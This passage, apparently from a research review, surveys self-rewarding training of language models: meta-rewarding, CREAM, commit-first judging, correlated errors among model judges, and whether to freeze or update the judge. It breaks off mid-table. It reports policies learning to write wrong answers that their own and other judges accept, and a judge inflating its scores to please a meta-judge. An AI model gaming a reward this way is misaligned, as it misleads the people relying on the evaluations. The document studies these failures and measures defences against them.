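counts as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the longest in a matching band at the bottom. If scores run from 3 to 5 and $\rho$ is 0.4, for example, the preferred answer is the shortest to score 4.2 or more. This kept average length near 2,000 characters over four rounds, but the researchers had to raise $\rho$ from 0 in the first round to 0.4 in the last.

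The next table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding under similar length control. Agreement means agreement with human rankings of 580 answers to 190 prompts, and wins are length-controlled wins on AlpacaEval.

| | Meta-Rewarding: agreement | Meta-Rewarding: wins | Self-rewarding: agreement | Self-rewarding: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 63.2% | 25.5% | 63.2% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 57.7% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 26.9% |
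| Round 2 | 66.6% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 30.4% |
| Round 3 | 63.4% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 34.9% |
| Round 4 | 63.0% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 35.5% |

The win rate rose in every round, but the judge's agreement with people ended where it had started. It dropped in the first round, peaked in the second and then fell back. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, so the gain was lost once the model went back to training on answers alone. They suspected that the model's answers had drifted too far from the human-written ones in the test.

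The judge's accuracy also did not predict how much the policy would gain. The model from round 1 supplied the rewards for round 2, so the judge with the lowest agreement (57.7%) produced the largest gain in wins (4.8 points), while the judge with the highest agreement (66.6%) produced a gain of 2.8 points. The test is small and $\rho$ changed between rounds, so these figures cannot show that accuracy is unimportant, but they give little support to the idea that the policy improved because the judge did.

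The judge's agreement with GPT-4 improved more, rising from 51.5% to 57.4% on pairs of answers where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, although the original model had already reached 56.0% before any fine-tuning for judging. AlpacaEval's grader is also a version of GPT-4, so a judge that moves closer to GPT-4's preferences but no closer to people's will tend to produce a policy that does well on AlpacaEval whether or not people would like its answers more.

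The meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first, and 98% of the time after one round of training. The judge was trained on these preferences, and its average score for answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Since the original model was fixed, the judge had become more generous. Generous scoring alone would do no harm under DPO, but scores crowded near the maximum are harder to tell apart. The meta-judge also increasingly favoured whichever judgment came first, which the researchers said hindered further improvement in round 3.

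The judge exploited the meta-judge in the way a policy exploits a judge. It earned better ratings by giving higher scores, without becoming lastingly more accurate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, says the most consequential open question about such methods is whether training a model to check its own work escapes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere. In this experiment, at least part of the problem moved to the meta-judge.

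### Using disagreement as a warning

Other researchers accepted that the self-judge would make mistakes and tried to limit how much the policy learned from them. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argued that these errors begin when a model has to choose between two answers of similar quality. Its choice is close to arbitrary, but DPO treats it as certain, and later rounds build on the mistake.

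CREAM checks each round's ranking against that of the previous round's model. It does not ask either model for a score, because the researchers found that models with about 7 billion parameters judged poorly when prompted to do so. Instead, it uses the reward implied by DPO,

$$r(y) = \log \pi_t(y) - \log \pi_0(y),$$

which measures how much more probable the answer $y$ has become since the start of training. The current and previous models each rank five answers per prompt in this way. The consistency rate $C$ is the share of answer pairs that both models put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. Training then minimises

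$$C \cdot L(\text{ranking}) + (1-C) \cdot L(\text{reversed ranking}),$$

where $L$ is the DPO loss. This has the same effect as a soft label with probability $C$. If the two models agree on 90% of pairs, the policy learns a firm preference, and if they agree on half, it learns none. Because $C$ is an average, it softens every label in a round equally and does not pick out the doubtful ones.

The researchers tested Llama-3 on five sets of questions covering science, social reasoning and mathematics. Each set has an answer key, so the scores do not depend on a model's judgment. The experiment ran for five rounds, longer than most.

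| | Plain self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Round 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| Round 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Round 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| Round 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| Round 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

The plain loop improved for one round but finished almost 12 points below where it began, so a study that stopped after one round would have reported a success. On GSM8K it fell from 78.4% to 59.3%. CREAM peaked later and lost only a point afterwards. The older Llama-2 gained much less from CREAM, reaching 50.5% after two rounds, compared with 59.4% when an outside reward model, helped by the answer labels, did the ranking.

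The first round complicates the explanation. $C$ averaged only 0.39, so the loss gave more weight to the reversed ranking than to the model's own. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points, a gain that is hard to attribute to the model's judgment.

A self-rewarding model contains two judges, one that answers a judging prompt and one implied by the model's DPO probabilities. In Zhou and colleagues' rerun, the two picked different winners for about half of all pairs, the rate expected if one chose at random. To fix this, they train the judges to agree and to be confident, and use a pair for DPO only when both choose the same winner. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0% over three rounds, and answers grew to 2,161 characters instead of 2,871.

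On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known preferences, the model's two judges were more accurate when they agreed than either was alone. But two judges that share weights can also share mistakes, and training them to agree could make a shared mistake harder to detect. The GSM8K score barely changed, from 49.2% before training to 48.9% after, so there is no sign that the gains extended to mathematics.

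### When the signal fades

A self-rewarding loop can also stall without any judge exploitation. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's best and worst answers grow more alike as it trains. With Llama-3.1-8B, the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold over four rounds. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, and the paper proves that the size of each update is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of them, so the update goes to zero as that distance does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* similarly concludes that self-training can make a model worse through optimization dynamics alone, even when the reward model is not at fault.

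Their method draws the two answers from different points in training. The rejected answer comes from the initial model whenever its worst answer scores below the current model's worst. The preferred answer can come from a temporary "future" model, made by training the current one a step ahead. The current model still does all the scoring. After two of these longer rounds, the AlpacaEval win rate reached 29.4%, compared with 19.7% after four ordinary rounds with similar compute. Four rounds with only the change to rejected answers reached 29.1%, so the future model added little. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the advantage almost disappeared (33.7% against 32.9%).

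The researchers also replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a model built for judging. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as the self-judge, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better, with both the old and new methods. This is some evidence against the idea that the self-judge gains a special advantage by developing alongside the policy.

### A better policy with the same judge

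In mathematics, researchers can check the policy and the judge separately. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model judge individual steps of a solution instead of scoring the whole. At each step, the policy writes six candidates and compares them in pairs. The candidate with the most wins becomes the next step and forms a DPO pair with the candidate that has the fewest. The researchers chose this design because they believed models were poor at grading long solutions. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o agreed with people 88% of the time when comparing steps, but only 32% when scoring complete solutions.

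Over three rounds, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for a 72-billion-parameter one. With ordinary self-rewarding, the smaller model gained 1.2 points and the larger one lost 1.3. Most of the larger model's 4.7-point gain came from two small competition tests, where it solved eight more problems out of 70, and its average gain on the other four tests was 1.3 points.

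The judge, however, did not improve. On 500 held-out comparisons, the smaller model's accuracy was 92.8% before the first round and 92.2% after the last, and the larger model's was 95.6% both times. Nearly all of that accuracy came from the starting data, which the researchers had built with a reward model trained on human-labelled steps and with OpenAI's o1. A policy can therefore improve for several rounds without its self-judge improving, if the judge starts out accurate, but the evidence that a self-judge can keep improving is much weaker.

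*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives one theoretical explanation of how a loop can help without a better judge. In its analysis, a single round of self-rewarding is likely to fail if the initial model is poor. Repeated rounds first stabilise the model by rewarding the outputs in which it is already confident, and after that the model learns efficiently from more data. The early rounds do not aim at any external preference. This explanation fits the early gains in many experiments, but it also suggests that a confidently wrong model could stabilise on its errors.

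### What a model's grade can show

Most of the reported gains from self-rewarding are wins awarded by GPT-4 or GPT-4o. These wins are some evidence of real improvement, because a Llama policy that had learned only to exploit quirks of Llama's judging should not win more often under a different model. But models often share biases, and a policy that exploits a shared bias will score higher with the outside grader too. Length is the clearest example. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, turning off length control for the last round of ordinary self-rewarding raised the raw win rate from 35.4% to 36.1% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 35.5% to 34.7%. The length-controlled rate corrects for this bias only because someone had identified and measured it. It would not correct for a preference for a confident tone or tidy formatting.

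The grader can also influence the training. In the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments, GPT-4o evaluated the answers that taught the model to judge, and the researchers kept the evaluations that matched existing rankings. GPT-4o then graded the finished policies, so some of its preferences could have affected both the training and the final grades.

Three of Yuan and colleagues' team also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. Models from later rounds beat the baseline by more, in line with GPT-4's verdicts. This makes it unlikely that the whole gain was an illusion, but the sample was small and people can favour longer answers too.

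Benchmarks with answer keys avoid these biases, but they often test skills that the training did not target. Under ordinary self-rewarding, GSM8K scores fell by 2.6 points in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, barely changed in Zhou and colleagues', and rose by 2 points in the Temporal Self-Rewarding baseline. Those loops trained mainly on general instructions, so small changes in math scores are weak evidence of whether the judge was rewarding better answers. The CREAM experiments are more informative because most of their training prompts were the same kinds of questions as the tests. They also compared the model's rankings of its own answers with correct labels. Even with CREAM's regularization, ranking accuracy never exceeded 70%.

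## What does a policy learn from its own verdicts?

Most self-rewarding experiments trained on general instructions and used another model to grade the results, so their evidence of exploitation is indirect. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou ran a similar loop on GSM8K, where an answer key shows which of the judge's verdicts are wrong. The policy learned to write wrong answers that its judge accepted, and other judges accepted many of them too.

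### Checking the judge against a hidden key

A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, then graded each answer from 0 to 1. When grading, it saw the question, the working and the final answer, and its instructions told it to solve the problem independently. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance, and each DPO pair paired an accepted answer with a rejected one to the same question. Zhou ran two rounds of this with three random seeds and kept the answer key out of every prompt and reward.

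On 1,319 test questions, the pass rate in these runs rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. Over five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy still did not clearly change.

The judge changed along with the policy, so a more lenient judge grading unchanged answers could have produced the same rise. To test this, Zhou had the original model grade wrong answers from before and after training. The original model's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% at 4 billion parameters, from 44% to 93% at 8 billion and from 60% to 89% at 14 billion, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were shorter than before, with a clean structure and faulty arithmetic, which rules out a simple preference for longer answers.

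A control run shows that the judge's reward, not DPO, widened the judge–truth gap. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the answer key and kept everything else the same, the gap moved by less than one point and accuracy rose by three points. With the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat.

The loop did not always lead to exploitation, however. Zhou repeated it five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate did not rise. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer who tried the loop once could easily have concluded that it was safe.

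### Why accuracy limits the damage

Accuracy in the main experiment was low by design, because the answer format left no room for long reasoning. That gave the judge many wrong answers to accept. The judge–truth gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, 1 − accuracy, and equals it only if the judge accepts every answer.

Zhou calls the bound falsifiable, but it is arithmetic and holds for any judge. The experiments test how close training comes to it.

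| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Observed gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths, 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| School maths, 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Variants of school maths questions, 4B model, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
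| TruthfulQA, 4B model | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were correct, and training did not inflate its scores. In the third row, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the gap was small mainly because few answers were wrong. High answer accuracy therefore limits the harm a bad judge can do but does not improve the judge.

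The judge's starting leniency matters too. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and the gap between its pass rate and accuracy grew less than Qwen's. Zhou multiplies the starting false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers to rank settings by risk before training. The ceiling on the gap also assumes that accuracy doesn't fall. In the CREAM experiments, plain self-rewarding cut accuracy from 80% to 69%, which raises the largest possible gap from 20 points to 31. The bound is of little use for essays or advice, because an answer is seldom simply right and a policy can nearly always write something worse that the judge scores higher.

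Suppressed reasoning is the most artificial part of the study, but exploitation does not depend on it. Zhou also let a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model reason freely as it wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, and used best-of-n selection with the same model as judge. The gap grew from 20 points with one program to 59 with 16, while the share of selected programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

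The policies had at most 14 billion parameters, nearly all the training was on school mathematics, and no run lasted more than five rounds. The evidence therefore does not show how a frontier model would behave over a long training run.

### Other judges accept the same errors

Zhou had several other models grade the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers, without training these graders. If the policy had exploited quirks specific to its own judge, a different model should have caught the errors.

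| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the self-judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The figures come from the seed in which the unanimous panel did best. Across three seeds, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

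Every judge became easier to fool. Llama's false-positive rate rose by 9 points and the self-judge's by 26, so part of what the policy learned was specific to Qwen. If the judges' errors were independent, all three judges would accept about 47% of the wrong answers at these individual error rates. The real panel accepted 55%, and the extra eight points come from the judges' tendency to accept the same wrong answers. Most of the panel's failure comes from training having made the answers more convincing to each judge separately.

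Averaging works when judges make unrelated mistakes, because one judge's error tends to cancel another's. Suppose instead that each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Call this plausibility $s$, and let $q_i(s)$ be the probability that judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with that plausibility. If every $q_i$ rises with $s$, so does their average, and so does the chance that a majority, or all of them, will accept. Training that makes wrong answers more plausible therefore raises the panel's score under any of these rules. For a unanimous panel of $n$ judges whose errors are otherwise independent, Zhou shows that

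$$\text{panel's false-positive rate} \ge f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_n,$$

where $f_i$ is the false-positive rate of judge $i$ alone. The right-hand side is the rate for fully independent judges, so the panel accepts at least as many wrong answers as they would.

The argument depends on all the judges responding to the same signal, so it wouldn't apply to a panel in which one member ran the program or looked up the fact. Zhou rewarded the policy for satisfying three judges that only read the answer, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, as the argument predicts. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that played no part in the reward accepted 56% of the wrong answers before training and 85% after.

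### How far models share mistakes in general

Models can share errors without being trained against a judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable.

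A formula from survey statistics expresses what this costs a panel. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of items. Cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. The correct labels were the majority votes of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible minority readings.

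Using the best available models doesn't remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known preferences. On RewardBench the three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On safety pairs, which are closer to questions of values, average accuracy was 71%, the correlation was 0.60, and a majority vote was right only 68% of the time. Adding the other frontier judges and five small open models, whose errors were different enough to be useful, raised the majority vote's accuracy on the safety pairs to 71%.

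Rubrics do not make judges' errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with a separate class of judge called decision models, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The experiments could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training data, overly literal reading of the criteria, and disagreement among the human raters.

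These measurements show how much the judges' errors overlap before a policy trains against the panel. Zhou's panel results suggest that training can make matters worse.

### Is the problem that models prefer their own work?

A self-judge might fail simply because it favours its own writing, which a separate judge would easily fix. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested for this preference on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check the answers. Strong models mostly preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when a strong model's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it usually still chose its own. Qwen2.5-72B did so 86% of the time on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the bias.

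These figures do not show that authorship is the cause. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges preferred the substitute almost as often. On average, their preference for the substitute accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. They also found only limited evidence that reasoning before judging reduces the remaining self-preference.

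Some real self-preference remained on open-ended prompts. On AlpacaEval, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge was still 12 points more likely to choose its own inferior answer than an equally inferior one from another model. Other models voted on which answers were inferior, so this result is less certain than one based on an answer key. But a self-judge fails mostly on questions it can't answer, and a new judge that can't answer them either would fail in much the same way.

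### Making the judge answer first

A judge that can solve a problem may still accept a wrong answer to it. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of the GSM8K questions, yet as a judge it accepted nine in ten of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, meaning that seeing an answer makes the judge more likely to agree with it. When told to recompute the solution and to reject when unsure, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

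In commit-first judging, the judge writes down its own final answer before making any comparison, and accepts the policy's answer only if the two match. This lowered the false-positive rate from 0.719 to 0.012, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. That test used only 128 questions, so 0.012 means the judge accepted about one wrong answer. A larger test, on the full test set, supports the result. With the policy's answer hidden until the judge had finished, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

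The remedy also prevented exploitation when used as a training reward. Over three seeds, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. However, accuracy stayed flat, so the policy did not improve in these short runs.

Extra computation may explain part of the improvement. Zhou capped the ordinary judge's output at 256 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room to work through a problem. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

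### What the judge cannot solve

The protection has a limit that follows directly from the matching rule. Suppose the policy's answer is wrong. The judge accepts it only if its own answer is the same, in which case its own answer is also wrong. Therefore

$$\text{false-positive rate} \le 1 - \text{the judge's solving accuracy},$$

with accuracy measured on the questions that the policy got wrong. The judge has to reach its answer independently, because otherwise its accuracy when working alone says little about its accuracy with a wrong answer in front of it. In Zhou's experiment the ceiling was about 7%. The actual rate was lower because the judge and the policy usually made different mistakes. The recomputing judge's 71.9% was far above the ceiling, which shows that it was not really solving the problems independently.

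Commit-first judging is worse than no reward on a question that the judge always gets wrong, because the only answer that can pass is the judge's own mistake.

This matters most when a model judges itself. Zhou's policy was right 20% of the time and its judge 93% of the time, although they were the same model, because only the judge could reason at length. In ordinary training both would be able to reason, and the judge would tend to fail on the same questions as the policy, so the remedy would be weakest where there was most to exploit. This happened in the programming experiment. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own programs, committing first raised the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of its own solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first lowered the gap from 38 to 23 points.

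Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the remedy with much stronger models. In each run, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 solutions to each of four small programming tasks, and a search kept the ones that scored best on visible tests and on Claude Opus 4.8's verdict. On the task of merging overlapping intervals, with an ordinary judging prompt, 90 of 96 solutions in one run and 93 in the other scored highly but failed hidden tests. The judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. With commit-first judging, neither run produced any such solutions.

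On a second task, reading durations written as text, the judge's own solution was wrong. Commit-first judging raised the number of high-scoring failures from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the solutions settled at 0.667 on the hidden tests, the same score as the judge's own answer, while the visible score was 0.99. The other two tasks were too easy to test anything.

Gozel recommends having the judge attempt a sample of tasks before relying on it, which cost pennies here. A stronger model is not always the safer judge. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts and was rarely fooled even under ordinary judging, while Opus solved it once in three. Opus's success with commit-first judging may therefore have been partly luck. The study is tiny, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges. Still, the study's survey of eight widely used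 evaluation toolkits suggests that commit-first judging is rare in practice. Of the 24 default judging setups where it would apply, none used it, and nine prompted the judge to work through the problem with the answer in view.

### Work with no single answer

Commit-first judging requires checking whether two answers match, so it doesn't work for essays, where two good answers will always differ. A judge could instead write its own essay and use it as a reference, but evidence from ordinary evaluation suggests that this would go wrong. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave judges correct reference answers written by others. On factual questions with one right answer, a reference raised the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad answers) from 65% to 92%. On news summaries, a reference led to more false flags. A judge with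 only the original article wrongly flagged 31% of accurate sentences. When it also had a good human-written summary, it wrongly flagged 70%, apparently because it treated anything missing from that summary as an error.

Kumar and colleagues did not train a policy on these verdicts. If a judge behaved the same way when used to provide rewards, it would penalise good work that made different choices from its own, and the policy would learn to imitate the judge's choices. Since the reference would also be the judge's own work, any gaps in its taste or knowledge would become part of the standard.

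Zhou suggests that for open-ended work the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer. The web-agent judge that writes its criteria before seeing the agent's actions already does something similar. Committing first stops the judge from adjusting its standards to fit the work it is grading, but the judge can still misapply a criterion or leave one out.

### A self-judge that worked

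Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, report a much better outcome. They used GRPO to train Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, (7 × 3) − 2 makes 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. An untrained copy of the same model judged the answers, and a program measured the judge's errors without affecting the reward. The policy improved by about 20%, as much as when the program supplied the reward.

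That result came from the best of four judging prompts. With the other three, the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its reward rose further above its true score. Simonds and colleagues had refined the prompts to reduce false positives. The loop needed no answer key for its reward, but they relied on comparison with the program to recognise which prompt was safe to use.

Countdown solutions are also easier for a judge to check than answers to school mathematics problems. The judge only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that the solution uses the right numbers, whereas checking the final answer to a word problem usually requires solving the problem again. Simonds and colleagues also gave the judge only the final answer, while Zhou's judge received working that could sway its verdict. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. Ease of checking probably matters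 most, but the three failed prompts show that it isn't enough.

Integration problems have the same advantage, since differentiating a proposed answer is easier than finding it. On a simple set of these problems, the judge misjudged about 10% of answers in each direction, and the policy still improved. The false-positive rate rose gradually during training as the judge correctly rejected fewer answers. In another experiment, the model wrote its own practice problems and judged its own solutions. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam for an integration contest at MIT, a reported gain of 8%. The exam has only 20 questions, so the gain amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers.

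GPT-4o scored 42% on that exam, yet a stronger Qwen policy trained with GPT-4o as judge rose from 50% to 67%. As a commit-first judge, GPT-4o would have rejected correct answers to every problem it couldn't solve, which was more than half of them. Seeing the candidate answer therefore helps when the judge can use it in a check, such as differentiating it, but is risky when the judge can only assess whether it looks right. Simonds and colleagues kept their judges fixed throughout, which they suspected was why the run in which Qwen judged itself levelled off. They proposed letting the judge improve with the policy.

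## Is it safer to freeze the judge or to update it?

A frozen judge keeps the same flaws throughout training, so the policy has the whole run to find them. Simonds and colleagues proposed letting the judge improve with the policy, which could repair those flaws as the policy exposes them.

Repairing a judge requires some sign of which verdicts were wrong, though, and a basic self-rewarding loop has none. The judge shares weights with the policy, so it changes only when the policy is trained on the judge's verdicts. If many of those verdicts are wrong, the next judge may be worse, and it then labels the data for the following round. Freezing the judge leaves its errors in place but prevents training on them from making it worse.

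### Agreement on the policy's current answers

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both freezing and updating the judge in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. In their main experiments, a model wrote five answers to each question in a safety dataset, judged each answer safe or unsafe, and trained on the resulting pairs. GPT-5 served as the oracle, whose verdicts the researchers treated as correct. Answer quality is the share of the model's answers that the oracle accepts.

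They also defined self-reward fidelity, which measures how far the judge agrees with the oracle on the answers the policy currently writes. If $o$ is the oracle's score for an answer and $r$ the judge's, both between 0 and 1, fidelity is the average of

$$1 - |o - r|.$$

With yes-or-no verdicts, this is the share of answers on which the two agree. Rejecting good answers lowers it, as does accepting bad ones. *EvoRS* (2026) likewise recommends checking judges on the policy's current answers as well as on a fixed test set.

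Zhu and colleagues varied fidelity without changing the model by flipping some of the judge's labels in the first round. They then ran three rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, whose answer quality started at 89.9%. With no labels flipped, fidelity was 84.8% and answer quality rose to 92.2%. Flipping 5% of the correct labels lowered fidelity to 80.6% and cut the gain to 0.3 points. When fidelity was 76.3%, answer quality fell by 6.1 points, and when it was 72.1%, answer quality fell by 13.3 points.

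These thresholds do not carry over to other models or tasks. A judge that called every answer safe would have had a fidelity of 89.9% here, higher than the real judge's, and would have given DPO nothing to learn from. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the transition came at about 75–77%. That model's fidelity was only 71.8% to begin with, and ordinary self-rewarding, with no flipped labels, cut its answer quality from 88.6% to 45.4%. (CREAM's check against the previous round's rankings softened the fall, to 56.4%.)

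Monitoring fidelity takes little labelling if some outside judgment is available. With 32 labelled answers, fidelity estimates averaged 90.5% for a healthy run and 73.3% for a failing run, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points.

### After the same first update

Training on wrong labels would do some harm regardless of which judge was used afterward. To separate that harm from the effect of changing the judge, Zhu and colleagues gave two runs an identical first round, with the same answers, flipped labels and training pairs. In each later round, one run used its current model as the judge, and the other used a frozen copy of the original model. Both policies kept training and generating new answers.

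| Fidelity of first-round labels | Change in answer quality, shared first round | Further change, updating judge | Further change, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 points | −1.6 points | −0.1 or less |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 or less |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, the wrong labels directly lowered the policy's score by about half a point. Nearly all the damage came later, from the judge those labels had helped train. At 76.3%, the first round improved the policy, so a developer who checked answer quality at that point would have seen no sign of a problem.

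The researchers flipped labels only in the first round, so from the second round on, the frozen run used the original, undamaged judge. This gave it an advantage that the fidelity figures don't show. The control therefore compares retraining a judge on one bad batch with returning to a sound judge. It doesn't test a frozen judge that is right only 72.1% of the time and repeats its errors in every round. Freezing the judge also didn't undo the harm, and the policy stayed roughly where the first round had left it.

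A second set of experiments partly fills this gap, because the disturbance lasted for the whole run. The researchers left the labels alone and changed the training questions, either by favouring those on which the judge was unreliable or by adding text that changed the judge's scores. With the first method, answer quality fell by 2.5 points in the first round under both judges. Over the next two rounds, it fell another 12.9 points with the updating judge and rose 0.3 points with the frozen one. With the second method, it fell 9.3 points over those two rounds with the updating judge and rose 1.6 points with the frozen one.

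Models produced both the labels and the final measure of quality, so the results measure agreement with GPT-5 rather than with people. In one test, using a small safety classifier instead of GPT-5 as the evaluator changed final answer quality by at most one point.

### Two roles in one set of weights

A step that trains the policy also moves the judge when the two share weights. Let $L_J$ be a loss that is low when the judge's verdicts match the oracle's, and let $g_J$ be its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. If $g_A$ is the gradient used to train the answers and $\eta$ is the step size, then after one small step

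$$L_J(\theta - \eta g_A) \approx L_J(\theta) - \eta \langle g_J, g_A \rangle.$$

The inner product $\langle g_J, g_A \rangle$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, a step that improves the answers also improves the judge, as Yuan and colleagues had hoped. Wrong verdicts distort $g_A$, and if they make the inner product negative, the step makes the judge worse. Zhu and colleagues prove both statements for a single small step, but they do not prove that the damage grows from round to round. The evidence for that is experimental.

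Their proposed defence, Projection Decoupling Defense, limits how far each update can move the judge. Before each round, it takes 16 fixed questions with answers and finds the directions in weight space that most directly change the model's verdicts on them. If the columns of $Q$ span those directions and $\Delta$ is the update that training would normally make, the defence applies

$$\Delta - \alpha QQ^{\top}\Delta$$

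instead. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this halves the predicted change in the 16 verdicts and leaves the rest of the update alone. The method needs no oracle labels and added 2.4% to training time. The next table gives answer quality for Llama-3.1-8B after three rounds, from a start of 89.9%.

| | Ordinary questions | Questions chosen for unreliable verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Updating judge | 92.2% | 74.5% |
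| Updating judge with the defence | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Frozen judge | 91.5% | 87.7% |

Updating the judge scored 0.7 points higher than freezing it under good conditions and 13.2 points lower under bad ones. These are single runs, so the smaller difference may be noise. With Qwen-2.5-7B and the unreliable questions, the frozen judge ended at 79.4%, against 81.7% for the defence, so freezing was not always the safest choice. On ordinary questions, the defence raised Llama-3.2-3B's final score from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below the model's starting score.

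The defence cannot distinguish changes that improve the judge from changes that damage it. Zhu and colleagues later used oracle labels to check what it had removed, measuring each component by its squared size. On ordinary questions, 45% of the removed material would have moved the verdicts closer to the oracle's and 40% would have moved them further away. On the unreliable questions, the shares were 15% and 76%. The method therefore removes some useful learning when the loop is healthy, and outside labels are needed to tell whether it is healthy.

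### A critic that failed either way

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, found no benefit from freezing the judge. They trained agents to complete tasks while obeying procedural rules, such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. In one appendix experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model worked on customer-service tasks and lost reward each time it broke a rule. Either ordinary code or the model itself, acting as critic, decided when it had broken one. Most attempts failed at first, so the attempts GRPO compared differed in little except their penalties.

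| Source of the penalties | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|
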